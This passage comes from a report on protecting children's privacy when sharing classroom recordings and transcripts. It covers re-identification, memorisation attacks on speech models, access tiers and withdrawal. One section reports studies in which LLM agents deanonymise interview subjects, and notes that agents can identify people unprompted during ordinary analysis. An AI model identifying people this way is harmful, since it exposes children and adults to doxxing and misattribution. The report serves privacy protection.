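| Sex, English or other language, special education | 1 | 1 |
| English or other language, special education | 0 | 2 |
| Sex, English or other language | 0 | 5 |
| Special education only | 0 | 5 |

Merging the languages protects five of the six children, but the English-speaking girl in special education remains unique. To reach a *k* of five, the team must remove either special education or both of the other details. Researchers could no longer use this table to find out whether speech recognition works worse for Vietnamese speakers.

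In a group of two, each person has little protection from the other. The smallest group in the third row is two boys who speak another language at home and receive special education. Each knows his own score, so he can work out the other's. The department describes the same problem in the Federal Register, using the example of two girls who failed to graduate.

Even a larger group can reveal information about each child in it. If all five girls who speak another language at home failed the test, anyone who knows one of them learns that she failed. K-anonymity also covers only the table, so if one of these girls says in the transcript that her grandmother counts in Vietnamese, that detail distinguishes her from the other four.

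### When someone knows the school, the date or the teacher

These counts depend on how far someone can narrow the search. Suppose a dataset covers 300 classes of 28 pupils, and each class has one Arabic-speaking boy in special education. Someone who knows only these traits about a boy has 300 candidates. If they also know his school, and the team recorded four classes there, four candidates remain, and knowing his teacher narrows the search to one.

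A date can narrow the search just as much if the team recorded only one class that day. Experts advised Liu and colleagues to document the time of day, the size of the classroom and special events that week, such as fire drills and pep rallies. These details help researchers interpret a lesson, but a pep rally in a known week could point to one school. Researchers seldom need the exact date, so the public version could give the school term and the lesson's place in the unit instead.

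A class is often easiest to identify through its teacher, partly because a teacher is a public figure, as one of Liu and colleagues' experts pointed out. School websites commonly list staff by grade or subject, and teachers may mention a previous job or the town they grew up in. Naming the teacher narrows the search for every pupil, so the team should disguise the teacher's voice and personal details as carefully as the children's, even if the teacher is happy to be named.

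It is safest to calculate *k* within each class, because someone may recognise the teacher. A *k* of 300 across the whole dataset gives little protection against a parent who knows which class a recording shows.

### Linking several lessons by the same child

A child who reveals little in one lesson may be easy to identify after twenty. Suppose each personal detail P14 mentions is true of one pupil in ten, and the details are unrelated. Of the 8,400 pupils, 840 would fit one detail, 84 would fit two, about eight would fit three, and about one would fit four. If the reader already knows the class, two details will often be enough to identify the child.

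The team can give each child a new code in every lesson of the public version and keep the permanent codes on a secure server. This makes it harder to link a child's records across lessons, but what the child says can still connect them. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tested whether language models could match two sets of writing by the same person (*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, 2026). One test split Reddit users' histories into an earlier and a later part. Across the matching tests, the best method found up to 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were right.

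The Reddit users had written far more than a pupil says in a few lessons, and they wrote about their own interests. Pupils in a mathematics class all talk about the same topic, such as fractions, so new codes would probably protect them better than they would protect Reddit users. The exception is a child who keeps mentioning the same unusual hobby.

### Language models that identify people from text

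Language models that can search the web can now work out in minutes who gave an anonymous interview, a task that once took a stranger hours. Lermen and colleagues gave such a system the profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, with names and links removed. It named 226 of them (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Under the GDPR, cost helps determine which means of identification are reasonably likely to be used, so a low price makes it harder to call such data anonymous.

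All of these users had publicly linked their accounts to their real identities, so they were probably easier to find than most people. Lermen and colleagues also tested the system on interviews about AI that the company Anthropic had published with identifying details removed. It identified nine of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. An earlier attack on the same interviews, described in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), had identified six of 24.

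*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) is the largest test so far. It used 822 artificial interviews, generated from public facts about real people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit. The five best set-ups identified 47% to 48% of the people. Without web search, three models identified 15% to 28% from what they had learned in training.

Wen and Li then tried several protections on 143 interviews that at least one of 12 set-ups had already solved:

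| Protection | Average share identified |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original removal of names | 75.1% |
| Presidio masks names, places and similar items | 62.0% |
| Presidio, then paraphrasing | 45.9% |
| Software deletes the passages most likely to help an attacker | 35.1% |
| False details replace the real ones | 34.2% |

After Presidio masked these interviews, at least one set-up could still name the person in 85.3% of them. The clues were mostly in ordinary phrases, such as a description of a job together with a project and a period of time. False details gave the best protection, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. So in lessons, replacing a child's name and birthday with surrogates will not mislead a model that can use everything else she said.

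These percentages should not be applied to pupils. The tests involved adults who had a public presence online and described their work at length, with first answers averaging 130 words. A ten-year-old has no publications or professional profile, and her average turn lasts less than two seconds. Even for adults, the figure is much lower when nobody selects the easy cases. Wen and Li searched all 1,250 of Anthropic's interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. Nobody has yet published a comparable test on children's lessons.

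For most pupils, the risk from a stranger with a search tool is probably lower still. The exceptions are children who appear in something public, such as a sports result, a parent's social media posts or a newspaper report about a fire station. The risk also grows with time, because a pupil recorded in 2026 may have a detailed public profile by 2040, when the published transcript will still be in circulation. Teachers resemble the people in these tests much more closely than pupils do.

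The systems also make mistakes that can hurt other people. When the right person appeared in the search results but a model did not choose them, it named a specific wrong person 82% of the time. If a model attributed Maya's story to another girl, that girl's family would have to deal with the rumour.

*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) examines how AI agents identify people by combining scattered clues that would not identify anyone on their own. According to Wen and Li's description of the paper, agents can do this during ordinary analysis, even when nobody has asked them to identify anyone. A researcher who asks an agent to summarise a class's progress could therefore get a pupil's name as well.

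Rewriting identifying details protects people better than masking names. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested this on 53 of Anthropic's interviews that an attack had matched to a person or a small group. After Presidio's masking, three attacking models still identified between 26 and 40 of them. Li and colleagues' system finds the details that could help someone search for the person and rewrites only those. It left between zero and seven interviews identifiable and kept 72% to 76% of the information about people's backgrounds and views that the researchers wanted to preserve.

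A team could rewrite the personal asides in a lesson transcript and leave the mathematics in the children's own words. Li and colleagues found that models a university can run on its own computers worked about as well as a commercial one.

A team can use similar models for its own check before release, but every web search sends details from the transcript to a search company. The team should also look at the model's searches, not only its final answer. Wen and Li found that when models told to protect privacy withheld a name, they had still come across it in 37% of cases.

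### Whether a trained model can reproduce the recordings

A team may share a model trained on the lessons but keep the recordings private. Someone might then try to make the model reproduce its training data (extraction) or to work out whether a particular person or recording was in that data (membership inference). *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) explains that extraction proves membership, but membership can be inferred without extracting anything.

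How much of its training data a model could reproduce depends on its type of output. A classifier that marks where a teacher builds on a pupil's idea outputs only labels. A language model trained to write classroom dialogue could repeat a pupil's remark word for word. A speech recogniser outputs text, so it can't play back a child's voice, but it can memorise speech from its training recordings.

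Researchers have measured how much speech recognisers memorise by adding artificial utterances to the training data, sped up to four times the normal rate. A recogniser can hardly transcribe these unless it has memorised them. In *Unintended Memorization in Large ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It* (2023), memorisation almost always reached the top of the scale when an utterance occurred 16 times in a large model's training data. *Efficiently Train ASR Models that Memorize Less and Perform Better* (2024) reports signs of memorisation even for utterances that occurred only once. Limiting how much each small batch of examples could change the model removed any detectable memorisation of utterances that occurred fewer than four times.

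To run these tests, researchers must give the model a recording of the utterance. Someone who already has the recording might learn that it was in the training data, but a stranger without it could not use this method to find out what a child said.

A speech recogniser can also retain traces of the people it was trained on. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR*, Ok, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a recogniser on 100 adults reading aloud, then tested whether software could tell from the model's internal workings that five of them had been in the training data. Using sentences the model had never heard, the software was right 75% of the time at the most revealing layer. For a model trained without those five people, the figure was 52%, close to guessing. Adjusting the first model to forget the five speakers lowered the software's overall score from 60.1% to 52.6%. The software needs access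 to the model's internal workings, so a team that offers transcription through a website exposes less than one that publishes the model.

Very large models seem to retain less about each recording. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models*, tested two models that take in sound and answer in text. On the two collections where the training and test recordings were most alike, the attacks scored between 49 and 52, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. In other collections, they found weak traces that depended on a particular voice saying particular words. These traces disappeared when a synthetic voice read the same words. Disguising children's voices before training might therefore protect them, but make the model somewhat less accurate.

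A classroom dataset is small, so a team would more likely use it to adapt an existing model, as Ok and colleagues did, than to train a very large one. Models that generate speech are the riskiest to adapt. *Hearing the Whispers* (2026) tested three and could identify which speakers and which individual recordings had been used, though speakers were easier to detect. Such a model may also be able to imitate the children it learned from, and a convincing imitation could harm a child even if the model never repeats a sentence from the lesson.

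Before releasing any model, the team can leave a few consenting pupils from each class out of the training data and check whether an attack can tell them from their classmates. Both groups need to be recorded in the same classrooms with the same microphones. In Dong and colleagues' study, an attack scored 93.8 on one well-known collection of audiobooks, but simple software that never used the model scored 99.8 because the training and test recordings already sounded different. The attack's high score was therefore not good evidence of severe memorisation.

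## Choosing who gets access, and handling withdrawal

Even after testing, a team will usually have some data that it cannot make safe without ruining it. For example, a recording of Maya's voice has to stay unaltered to be useful for building a children's speech recogniser. The team can still protect her by limiting who receives the recording and what they may do with it.

### Seven ways to share a lesson

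| Route | What the user receives | What the user signs | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public download | Files with identities removed | Nothing, or a standard licence | Copy, combine and keep the files |
| Registered access | Similar files | An account and a set of rules | The same, but the archive knows who has the files |
| Data use agreement | More revealing files | A contract, often with the user's institution | Analyse the files on their own computers for an agreed purpose |
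| Secure server | A view of files on a remote computer | A contract, often with ethics approval | Analyse the files there and take out results after a check |
| Sending code to the data | Results only | Terms for the program | Run an approved program without seeing the files |
| Synthetic data | Artificial lessons that resemble real ones | Often nothing | Test software or plan a study |
| Trained model only | A model, or a website that runs it | A licence | Transcribe or score new lessons |

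Sending code to the data is the least familiar of these. DARCLE's *Archiving* describes such a plan from researchers who study day-long recordings of young children. The raw recordings would stay encrypted on a secure server, where approved speech-processing programs could run on them. Researchers would see only anonymised results, such as when an adult or a child was speaking. The group had not yet decided how to approve programs.

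Approval is difficult because a program could copy a whole transcript into a file labelled "results". Genuine results can also reveal information about one child. Suppose a researcher asks for the average test score of all 25 pupils in a class, which is 70, and then for the average of the 24 who speak English at home, which is 70.5. The remaining pupil must have scored 25 × 70 − 24 × 70.5 = 58. Someone therefore has to check results before releasing them, including results from a secure server.

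Some of the experts Liu and colleagues interviewed suggested synthetic data, which would let people see what a dataset contains and try out their software. A language model could write an invented fractions lesson with the same mix of questions and answers as the real ones. Producing linked sound, video and text would be much harder. Invented pupils also make only the mistakes the model has learned to imitate, so a study of how children misunderstand fractions would still need real lessons. The team would also have to check that the model hadn't repeated real pupils' remarks.

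### The three levels proposed for EDSI

Experts advised EDSI to offer different versions of its data under different conditions. Liu and colleagues set out three levels:

- Level 0 is de-identified transcripts, which anyone can download from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where programmers share code, data and models.
- Level 1 is blurred video and masked audio, for users who sign a legal agreement.
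- Level 2 is raw video and audio, for users who have both a legal agreement and ethics approval. They can work with it only on a secure server.

The scheme has no level for test scores, survey answers, school records or reading samples. The reading samples should probably never leave the research team, because each one links a voice to a name. The other records belong at level 2 unless the team has tested them together with the transcripts.

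The experts disagreed about secure servers. One thought that a determined person could defeat even a secure server, and warned against releasing sound and video at all. A server stops users from downloading files, but it cannot stop someone from photographing the screen or remembering a face. An AI researcher had the opposite concern, that advanced methods require downloadable data.

### Matching public transcripts to restricted recordings

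The public transcripts contain the same words as the restricted recordings. An approved user who hears a distinctive sentence in a recording on the server can search for it in the public files and find the lesson in seconds, even if the team has changed every code and name.

If the public release also links pupil codes to test scores, a user who has heard the teacher say Maya's real name can look up her score without taking any file off the server.

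Level 0 does not give strangers access to the raw recordings, but it can weaken the protection of any information attached to the transcripts. It would also make a theft from the server worse, because a thief with thousands of hours of video could search the transcripts for "hospital" or "police" and go straight to those lessons.

Level 1 can also expose more names if one program removes them from the transcripts and another silences them in the audio, because someone with both files can find every name that either program missed. Suppose each program finds 97.7% of the names, the recall that two teams reported for tutoring transcripts. If the programs' mistakes are independent, 1 − 0.977², or about 4.5%, of the names are exposed, almost twice the 2.3% left in either file alone. The team can avoid this by making one list of names and removing the same ones from both files.

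The simplest way to limit matching is to leave individual pupils' records out of level 0. A stricter method is to use different classes at each level. With 300 classes, the team could publish transcripts from 100 and put recordings of the other 200 on the server. No public transcript would then have a matching recording on the server, but this would also prevent anyone outside the team from checking the public transcripts against the original sound.

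### NCTE, MET and TalkMoves

The NCTE transcripts come close to level 0. Parents and teachers agreed to the study and to public sharing of de-identified data for research. Users must agree never to use the data to harm pupils or teachers, for example by building tools that discriminate between groups or by punishing teachers for how they teach.

Demszky and Hill write that "it is not possible to recover the identity of teachers and students", because they withheld school and district names and de-identified the transcripts. They do not report trying to identify anyone, and their figures suggest that some teachers could be identified. Of the 317 teachers, 16% are men and 3% are Asian. If these traits are unrelated, the data include only one or two Asian men. A colleague who knew that one of them took part could probably find his lessons if his transcripts are linked to these details. Labels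 such as "Mrs. H" give further clues.

The pupils are better protected, because Demszky and Hill did not link the speakers in the transcripts to individual pupils' records. Someone who recognised a girl from a remark could not use her transcript label to look up her test score. However, she might still stand out in the class's table of pupils' records by a rare combination of details. It would be fairer to claim that a stranger is unlikely to identify most of the children.

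The MET videos are much harder to obtain. In 2022, Demszky and Hill reported that users needed a paid subscription and had to work through a remote server that did not support many kinds of machine learning. The collection had no transcripts. Several research teams had transcribed parts of it, but other researchers could not use their transcripts.

TalkMoves, by contrast, is a public collection of 567 mathematics lesson transcripts, labelled to show how teachers and pupils take part in discussion. Wang and Demszky, who used both TalkMoves and the NCTE transcripts, say that parents and teachers gave consent for the public datasets "when applicable", but give details only for NCTE.

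### TalkBank, HomeBank and Databrary

TalkBank, a group of spoken-language archives run from Carnegie Mellon University, lists four kinds of access in its *Access Levels*. Some collections require only an account with an email address. Others are for academic staff and clinicians, and students get access through their supervisors. Stricter collections require ethics training and an interview, and in the strictest, the contributor decides who may use the data.

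HomeBank, one of the stricter collections, contains day-long recordings made by small recorders that children wear. HomeBank has cleared the transcripts for public access, but only members can use the audio (*Corpora*). It asks applicants for membership to send a certificate of ethics training and discuss confidentiality in a short phone call (*Membership*).

This resembles EDSI's scheme, except that members can keep copies of the raw audio in their own laboratories. HomeBank therefore relies more on trust than a secure server does. Members sign HomeBank's *Data Use Agreement for Unvetted (Password-protected) Recordings*. They can share the data only with people they directly supervise, and must keep track of every copy. An assistant who moves to another university has to apply again.

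Researchers can publish useful work without sharing such recordings. In *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments*, Kocharov, Galama and Räsänen (2025) developed software that picks out adult speech a recogniser can transcribe reliably. They used four collections of recordings, three from HomeBank. They published their code and anonymised tables of words, and directed anyone who wanted the audio to HomeBank or the original researchers.

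Databrary, at New York University, specialises in unaltered video. According to its *Ethical Data Sharing*, researchers can share a video with other approved users only if everyone who appears in it has agreed. If one family in a classroom refused, the researchers would therefore have to remove that child from the video or keep all of it private. Participants can limit a recording to approved researchers, let those researchers also show clips to students and other audiences, or let anyone see it.

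A family that agrees to share recordings with approved researchers is sharing them with a very large group. More than 780 institutions have signed Databrary's agreement. Databrary gives each approved researcher access to all the shared datasets, for many purposes, without a separate agreement for each one. The researcher's own institution decides which uses need ethics approval. Parents might picture a few university laboratories when they hear "other researchers", so a consent form should give them some idea of how large the group is.

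### Rules on AI training and uploads

Archives wrote many of their rules before researchers routinely pasted data into chatbots. TalkBank's *Ground Rules* and ICPSR's *Policy on the Use of Large Language Models* (2024) now deal with this directly. The data-use rules in Databrary's *Terms and Conditions of Use* (2020, last revised February 2021) do not mention AI, but their general limits still apply.

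| Collection | Using the data in commercial models | Uploading the data to a commercial AI service |
|---|---|---|
| TalkBank | Companies may develop algorithms with the data but may not include the data in models | Allowed if the user has turned off storage |
| HomeBank audio | The same general rules | Apparently barred, because members may not share data with outside entities |
| ICPSR, public files | No redistribution without permission | Needs permission and a licensed service that keeps no data |
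| ICPSR, restricted files | No redistribution without permission | Barred; only a model isolated from the internet may process them, with permission |
| Databrary | No commercial use | Probably barred without permission, under the limits on copying and storage elsewhere |

TalkBank's rule on training is hard to apply to a speech recogniser. A recogniser normally contains no recordings, so a company might argue that it has only developed an algorithm. But researchers have shown that recognisers can memorise some of their training speech. A company should ask TalkBank before training one. TalkBank's suggested standard wording for consent forms adds to the uncertainty because it promises access to "registered researchers or clinicians", which a parent could reasonably take to exclude companies.

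TalkBank tells users which settings to change before they upload data to services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some of these settings stop a company from training on the data but don't necessarily stop it from storing them. ICPSR's approach is safer because it relies on a contract between the user's institution and the company. ICPSR also forbids using a model to draw connections that would make people easier to identify.

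In its policy, ICPSR oddly gives Llama as an example of a model that retains users' data. Llama is a family of downloadable models, and a copy on an isolated computer sends nothing to its maker, so a team should classify the whole set-up rather than the model's name. According to the policy, ICPSR's secure enclaves have no language models, which rules out many kinds of AI research on the data kept there.

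Some studies have since added their own rules. MIDUS, an American study of ageing, changed its conditions in March 2026 to forbid uploading any of its data, even the public files, to public AI platforms, according to ICPSR's *Using AI with MIDUS, NSHAP, Add Health and Other NACDA-hosted Data*.

Openly available transcripts are hard to control in this way. Wang and Demszky's software library, Edu-ConvoKit, includes a function that sends a conversation to OpenAI's models for a summary or teaching suggestions. Wang and Demszky ask users not to identify anyone or use the data for commercial gain, but no technical measure prevents either.

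### Terms for a data use agreement

For level 1, a team could combine terms that archives already use with some newer ones about AI. A short version might read:

> 1. We will use the data only for the project in our application, and only until 30 June 2029.
> 2. We will not try to identify anyone. If we recognise someone by accident, we will tell the university immediately and nobody else.
> 3. We will not imitate a speaker's voice or train a model that can do so. We will make voiceprints or face templates only with the university's prior approval, and delete them afterwards.
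> 4. We will not share the data, or any transcripts, measurements or models that we make from them, without written permission. Uploading data to an AI service counts as sharing.
> 5. We will keep a list of all copies of the data, everyone who can open them, and every model we train on the data.
> 6. We will report any loss, theft or misuse within 24 hours.
> 7. We will delete a child's data within five days of a request, and everything when the project ends, and confirm each deletion in writing.
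> 8. The university may inspect our records and computers, and may end our access at any time.

The ban on identifying people follows ICPSR's *Are there restrictions on what people can do with my data?*, which also requires users to report accidental identification. Databrary also forbids users from linking its data with outside data if this could identify someone. A classroom team could add this rule, since a company might otherwise compare the recordings with its customers' voices.

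The draft allows voiceprints with approval because a complete ban would prevent useful work, since software that separates speakers usually makes speaker embeddings. The university could let a researcher use embeddings to count how often each pupil speaks, but refuse a company that wanted to keep them.

The term on sharing covers more than recordings because other files can identify a child too. The agreement for *A Multimodal Dataset of Student Oral Presentations with Sensors and Evaluation Data*, which covers university students, bans users from passing on encrypted copies or features extracted from the recordings. It also requires them to ensure that any models they release do not reveal who took part. Companies can use the dataset for research and development on the same terms as academics.

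The five-day limit comes from the Carolinas Conversations Collection, which can require recipients to return or destroy every copy within that time. If a recipient does not comply, the collection complains to the ethics boards of both institutions. A company may not have an ethics board, so its agreement needs another penalty, such as a fixed payment.

A contract binds only the people who sign it, and a university will seldom know whether they are keeping to it unless it uses its right to inspect. Checking a few randomly chosen recipients each year would give all of them a reason to keep proper records. The university could start by asking for each recipient's list of copies, which takes little effort and would quickly show who has not kept one.

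### One request to withdraw

Suppose Pascal's mother agreed to everything in 2026 and writes to the university in 2028 to take him out of the data. To find his records, the team first needs either the file that links names to codes or a code that his family has kept. It then has to search for his reading sample, embeddings, turns in the transcripts, image in the videos, test scores and survey answers, and for places where other people mention him. It also has to decide what to do about backups.

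What happens next depends on how the team has shared the data:

| Route | What the university can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Public download | Replace the file | Every copy that people have already downloaded |
| Registered access | Replace the file and write to every user | Copies held by users who ignore the message |
| Data use agreement | Replace the file and require recipients to delete their copies | Copies that a recipient has hidden or forgotten |
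| Secure server | Delete his data from the server | Results that users have already taken out |
| Sending code to the data | Delete his data from the server | Results that users have already received |
| Synthetic data | Delete his data and generate a new set | Older sets, which may contain traces of his speech |
| Trained model only | Delete his recordings and retrain the model | Copies of the old model, if the university published it |

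Replacing a public file can draw attention to the child who has left, because anyone with the old version can compare the two and see whose words are missing. GitHub also keeps earlier versions unless the owner removes them from the project's history, and other users may have made their own copies. It would be safer to process withdrawals in batches at fixed dates, along with other corrections. For restricted data, however, the team can reach everyone who has a copy, so it should act at once.

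HomeBank requires members to delete files on request, for example when a participant withdraws. Databrary warns that it cannot guarantee to retrieve data from researchers who have already accessed them. It does not normally know participants' names, so the original researcher has to handle withdrawal requests. Databrary also keeps every file that researchers upload, even after a newer version replaces it. A team that has promised families full deletion should make a separate arrangement before uploading their recordings there.

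The university students' dataset has a vaguer policy. Its researchers will review each withdrawal request and decide what to remove while keeping the dataset coherent. A student could therefore stay in a group recording because removing them would spoil it. Families need to know before they sign whether the researchers or the participant makes the final decision.

Models are the hardest part of the request. If the university runs the only copy of a model, it can retrain it without Pascal's data, as long as it has recorded which lessons were used. Retraining may take little computing for a small classifier, but a university is unlikely to retrain a large speech recogniser for each withdrawal. It could instead leave him out of the next planned version, or adjust the current model to remove the influence of his voice. Ok and colleagues had some success with such adjustments in an experiment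 with adult speakers, but the team would have to test the result and could not promise that no trace remained.

Once other people have downloaded a model, the university can only ask them to switch to a newer one. The consent form should state this and whether withdrawal affects existing models.

The best time to withdraw is therefore before any release. TalkBank lets contributors delay access for up to two years after they hand over their data. A classroom team could do the same, and write to families shortly before the delay ends. Pascal's mother would then have a last chance to remove him from every copy.

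### How long to keep the raw files

Experts told Liu and colleagues that researchers should delete raw recordings as early as possible, and before the date in the consent form. One psychologist's app sends audio to a server that extracts the required measurements and then deletes the audio. This works when researchers know exactly what they want to measure, but the EDSI team wants a dataset for many uses, and its level 2 requires the raw recordings.

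Archives have good reasons to keep data, since later researchers may want to check a result or ask a new question. TalkBank has no plans to destroy its data, and Databrary tells researchers to remove promises of destruction from their consent forms. It notes that two large American funders, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, do not require destruction. The law is stricter for companies covered by COPPA. The amended rule bars them from keeping children's data indefinitely and requires a written policy on when they will delete it.

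A classroom team could keep different files for different lengths of time, depending on their use. Once it has labelled the speakers, it can delete the reading samples and voiceprints, which add a lot of risk and have little further use. It should delete the file that links names to codes once the last planned follow-up is over, and offer families a code to use in later requests. The raw recordings could stay on the secure server for a fixed period, say ten years, after which the team would have to justify any extension to an ethics board. Each deletion must include backups and copies held by contractors, such as the company that transcribed the lessons.

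### Deletion orders and a school-data breach

American regulators have sometimes ordered companies to destroy models as well as data. In 2022 the FTC announced a settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children that had collected personal information from users under 13 without proper parental consent. The company had to delete the information, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million. A 2023 order also required Edmodo, an online classroom platform, to destroy models built with children's data it had collected without consent from parents or authorisation from schools.

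The closest case to classroom speech involves Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. The US government accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings indefinitely and failing to delete all the data when parents asked. In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million and to stop improving its products with recordings that parents had asked it to delete. The Federal Trade Commission noted that children speak differently from adults, which made the recordings valuable for training Alexa to understand children.

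These cases relied largely on COPPA, which would not normally apply to a university's recordings, but they show what a deletion duty involves in practice. A company can destroy the right models only if it knows which children's data went into each one, so the draft agreement calls for a list.

Deletion is much less reliable after a theft. In December 2024, a hacker used a stolen login to enter a support website run by PowerSchool, whose software stores pupils' records for schools across North America. US prosecutors said the theft affected more than 60 million pupils and 10 million teachers. The stolen data varied between districts and included names, addresses, medical details and some Social Security numbers. PowerSchool paid a ransom and received a video that supposedly showed the hacker deleting the data. In May 2025, several school districts received new demands for money from someone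 who still had the stolen data.

Toronto's school board found that the theft could involve records going back to 1985, including those of people who had left school decades earlier. If classroom recordings were stolen, the children could not replace their voices as they could a stolen bank account number.

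## What wider sharing gains and what it costs

Restricting access to recordings protects the children in them but leaves developers very little child speech to work with. Hansen, Dutta and Grand (2025), in *Best Practices and Considerations for Child Speech Corpus Collection and Curation*, compare MyST, the largest collection of American children's speech they know of, with People's Speech, a large adult collection. MyST has about 230 hours of transcribed speech, and People's Speech has about 30,000.

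### The shortage of child speech

Most other collections of children's speech are much smaller. According to *CHILDES-Aligned* (2026), CMU Kids has nine hours of sentences read aloud, and OGI has about 75 hours, mostly of read sentences, single words and strings of digits. Many more collections are private. Few of these recordings resemble classroom discussion, such as a pupil explaining a fraction to others at her table.

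Developers of general speech recognisers use far more data. The *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a downloadable recogniser from the Chinese company Alibaba. One stage of its training used about 40 million hours of speech, mostly in Chinese and English, with software-generated transcripts.

Speech recognisers also make far more errors on children, with word error rates for leading systems of 40% to 80%, against less than 10% for adults, according to *Meet the winners of the On Top of Pasketti*. The range for children probably reflects difficult recordings, such as those of preschoolers or noisy rooms. *Kid-Whisper* reports that a small version of OpenAI's Whisper had an error rate of 13.9% on MyST, where the children wore headset microphones, and that further training on MyST reduced it to 9.1%.

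Sharing can increase the supply of usable speech data without recording more children. CHILDES, TalkBank's archive of children's conversations, has many long recordings whose timestamps are too unreliable for training a speech recogniser. In *CHILDES-Aligned Derived Corpus*, Zheng and Hasegawa-Johnson (2026) describe how their team corrected the timestamps and produced 413 hours of clips with matching transcripts, well above the amount of transcribed speech in MyST. They could do this only because earlier researchers had shared their recordings. Companies benefit less, because the clips are limited to non-commercial research and someone reviews each request by hand, according to the *CHILDES-Aligned* download page on Hugging Face.

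### The speech recognition challenge of 2026

The contest that DrivenData ran until April 2026 is the best evidence so far of what shared recordings can achieve. Participants worked with 519 hours of child speech, divided into nearly 560,000 utterances (Chung, 2026, *Child Speech Word & Phonetic ASR Challenge*). EDSI contributed some of the funding.

Contest participants downloaded part of the data from DrivenData and the rest from TalkBank, where they had to create an account and request access, which usually took a few days (TalkBank's *Child Speech Challenge*). In one of the contest's two tracks, participants had to identify the exact sounds each child made. That track had 153,067 training clips from 1,003 children, 92% of them from TalkBank (Glasheen and Bull, *Improving Automatic Speech Recognition for Kids*). Each clip came with an age band and codes that linked it to the same child's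 other clips.

The competition drew 828 people. In the other track, which asked for transcripts in ordinary written words, the best three entries had error rates of 19% to 20%. These were less than half the error rates of Whisper and of KidWhisper, a version of Whisper trained on children's speech. Flasterstein and colleagues estimate that training one of the best entries cost $50 to $250 in computing. DrivenData later retrained the winning systems on more data, including sensitive recordings, and released two open models.

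Some of the improvement came from better software rather than from the children's recordings. The winner of the word track, Kotaro Watanabe, published results that help to separate the two:

| System | Error rate, public test | Error rate, noisy recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Parakeet, an existing recogniser, with no further training | 32.0% | 56.8% |
| Parakeet, trained on the challenge recordings | 23.5% | 56.1% |
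| Qwen3-ASR, trained on the challenge recordings | 19.8% | 49.7% |
| Average of several trained Qwen3-ASR models | 18.9% | 48.4% |

Training Parakeet on children's speech accounted for about two thirds of the total improvement on the public test. The same training barely helped on noisy recordings, where even the final system got nearly half the words wrong. These are one competitor's figures, but they suggest that more recordings of single children speaking clearly would do little to improve classroom tools. Developers need recordings from real classrooms, which are harder to share because they include everyone in the room.

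A shared test also gives schools a better idea of how well a model works. In *Qwen3 ASR Children Words*, the competitor ZFTurbo posted a model with an error rate of 10% on ZFTurbo's own test and 20% on the contest's hidden test. A school that saw only the first figure would expect half as many errors as the hidden test found.

The contest shows that researchers can produce open tools without putting the recordings on a public website. It is weaker evidence that they can do so under strict controls, because hundreds of people could download the clips after a short approval process. In an earlier DrivenData contest, the organisers withheld the original recordings. Participants built systems to score spoken literacy exercises by pupils from kindergarten to third grade, using versions in which voice-cloning software had disguised the children's voices. Dorne and Glasheen explain in *Meet the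 Winners of the Goodnight Moon, Hello Early Literacy Screening Challenge* that the organisers then retrained the top three systems on the original recordings.

The retrained systems scored about 30% better on log loss, a measure that penalises confident wrong answers most heavily. This roughly indicates how much the disguise reduced performance, though the training and test recordings both changed. Even on disguised voices, the best systems scored 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Outsiders could therefore do most of the development without hearing a child's real voice. However, the systems were given the words each child was supposed to say, so the results may not carry over to an unscripted lesson.

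### What restrictions cost researchers

Restrictions affect some users far more than others. In 2025, DrivenData ran the contest on classroom video that Bueno and colleagues entered. Kucharczyk says that participants had to be affiliated with research institutions and accept strict data use agreements. DrivenData's *AIAI Challenge* page lists 28 participants, compared with 828 in the speech contest. The speech contest also offered more prize money ($120,000 against $70,000) and set a different task, so the access rules can't explain the whole difference.

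The winners' backgrounds suggest who such rules exclude. The top three in the speech contest's word track were an engineer at a meeting-transcription company, a freelancer and an algorithm engineer. None of them mentioned a research institution, so the video contest's rules would probably have excluded all three. A surgical resident at a university hospital won the video contest, which shows that an affiliation is only loosely related to expertise in classrooms.

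Ethics approval creates a similar barrier. A data scientist told Liu and colleagues that people outside universities often have no ethics board to apply to. Their proposed top level of access requires such approval, so it could exclude a small software company even if its security were excellent. Even for those with a board, approval to collect children's speech can take months, according to Hansen and colleagues, and approval to use someone else's recordings could also be slow.

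Experts told Liu and colleagues that less experienced users struggle with secure servers, and that most AI models need internet access, which a server may block. Researchers also work in different programming languages and lose time if the server doesn't support theirs. The experts suggested workshops, familiar software, more computing power and small grants for junior researchers. These would help, but they would need funding every year the server runs.

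Cleaning children's recordings, annotating them and ensuring privacy are also costly and slow, according to DrivenData. Hansen and colleagues recommend discarding any stretch of audio that contains a name. In a lesson, this would remove many of the moments when a teacher calls on a pupil, so researchers who study whom teachers call on would lose much of their evidence.

Blurring faces rules out research on expressions, but this may matter less in practice, because the experts Liu and colleagues consulted said that ordinary classroom cameras seldom capture faces well enough for such research. Children move around and block each other, and even several cameras can miss their faces. A team studying where pupils look could save the coordinates of each child's gaze and discard the footage of the face.

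Other studies can't use disguised voices. Researchers need the original sound to study how children with a particular accent pronounce "three twelfths", or to screen for a speech disorder. One compromise is to publish measurements of the sound and control access to the recordings, as PhysioNet's *Bridge2AI Pediatric Dataset Raw Audio Data Access* (2025) describes for a collection of children's voices. However, the published measurements only help researchers whose questions the original team anticipated.

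### Which children disappear from the data

A child can be missing from a dataset because a parent never returned the consent form or because software could not transcribe the child's speech. Both can happen to the same children. Opt-in consent often leaves out children from ethnic minorities, though not in every study. Experts who work with such data told Liu and colleagues that researchers too often leave out children with less common accents because software can't understand their speech, but they gave no figures.

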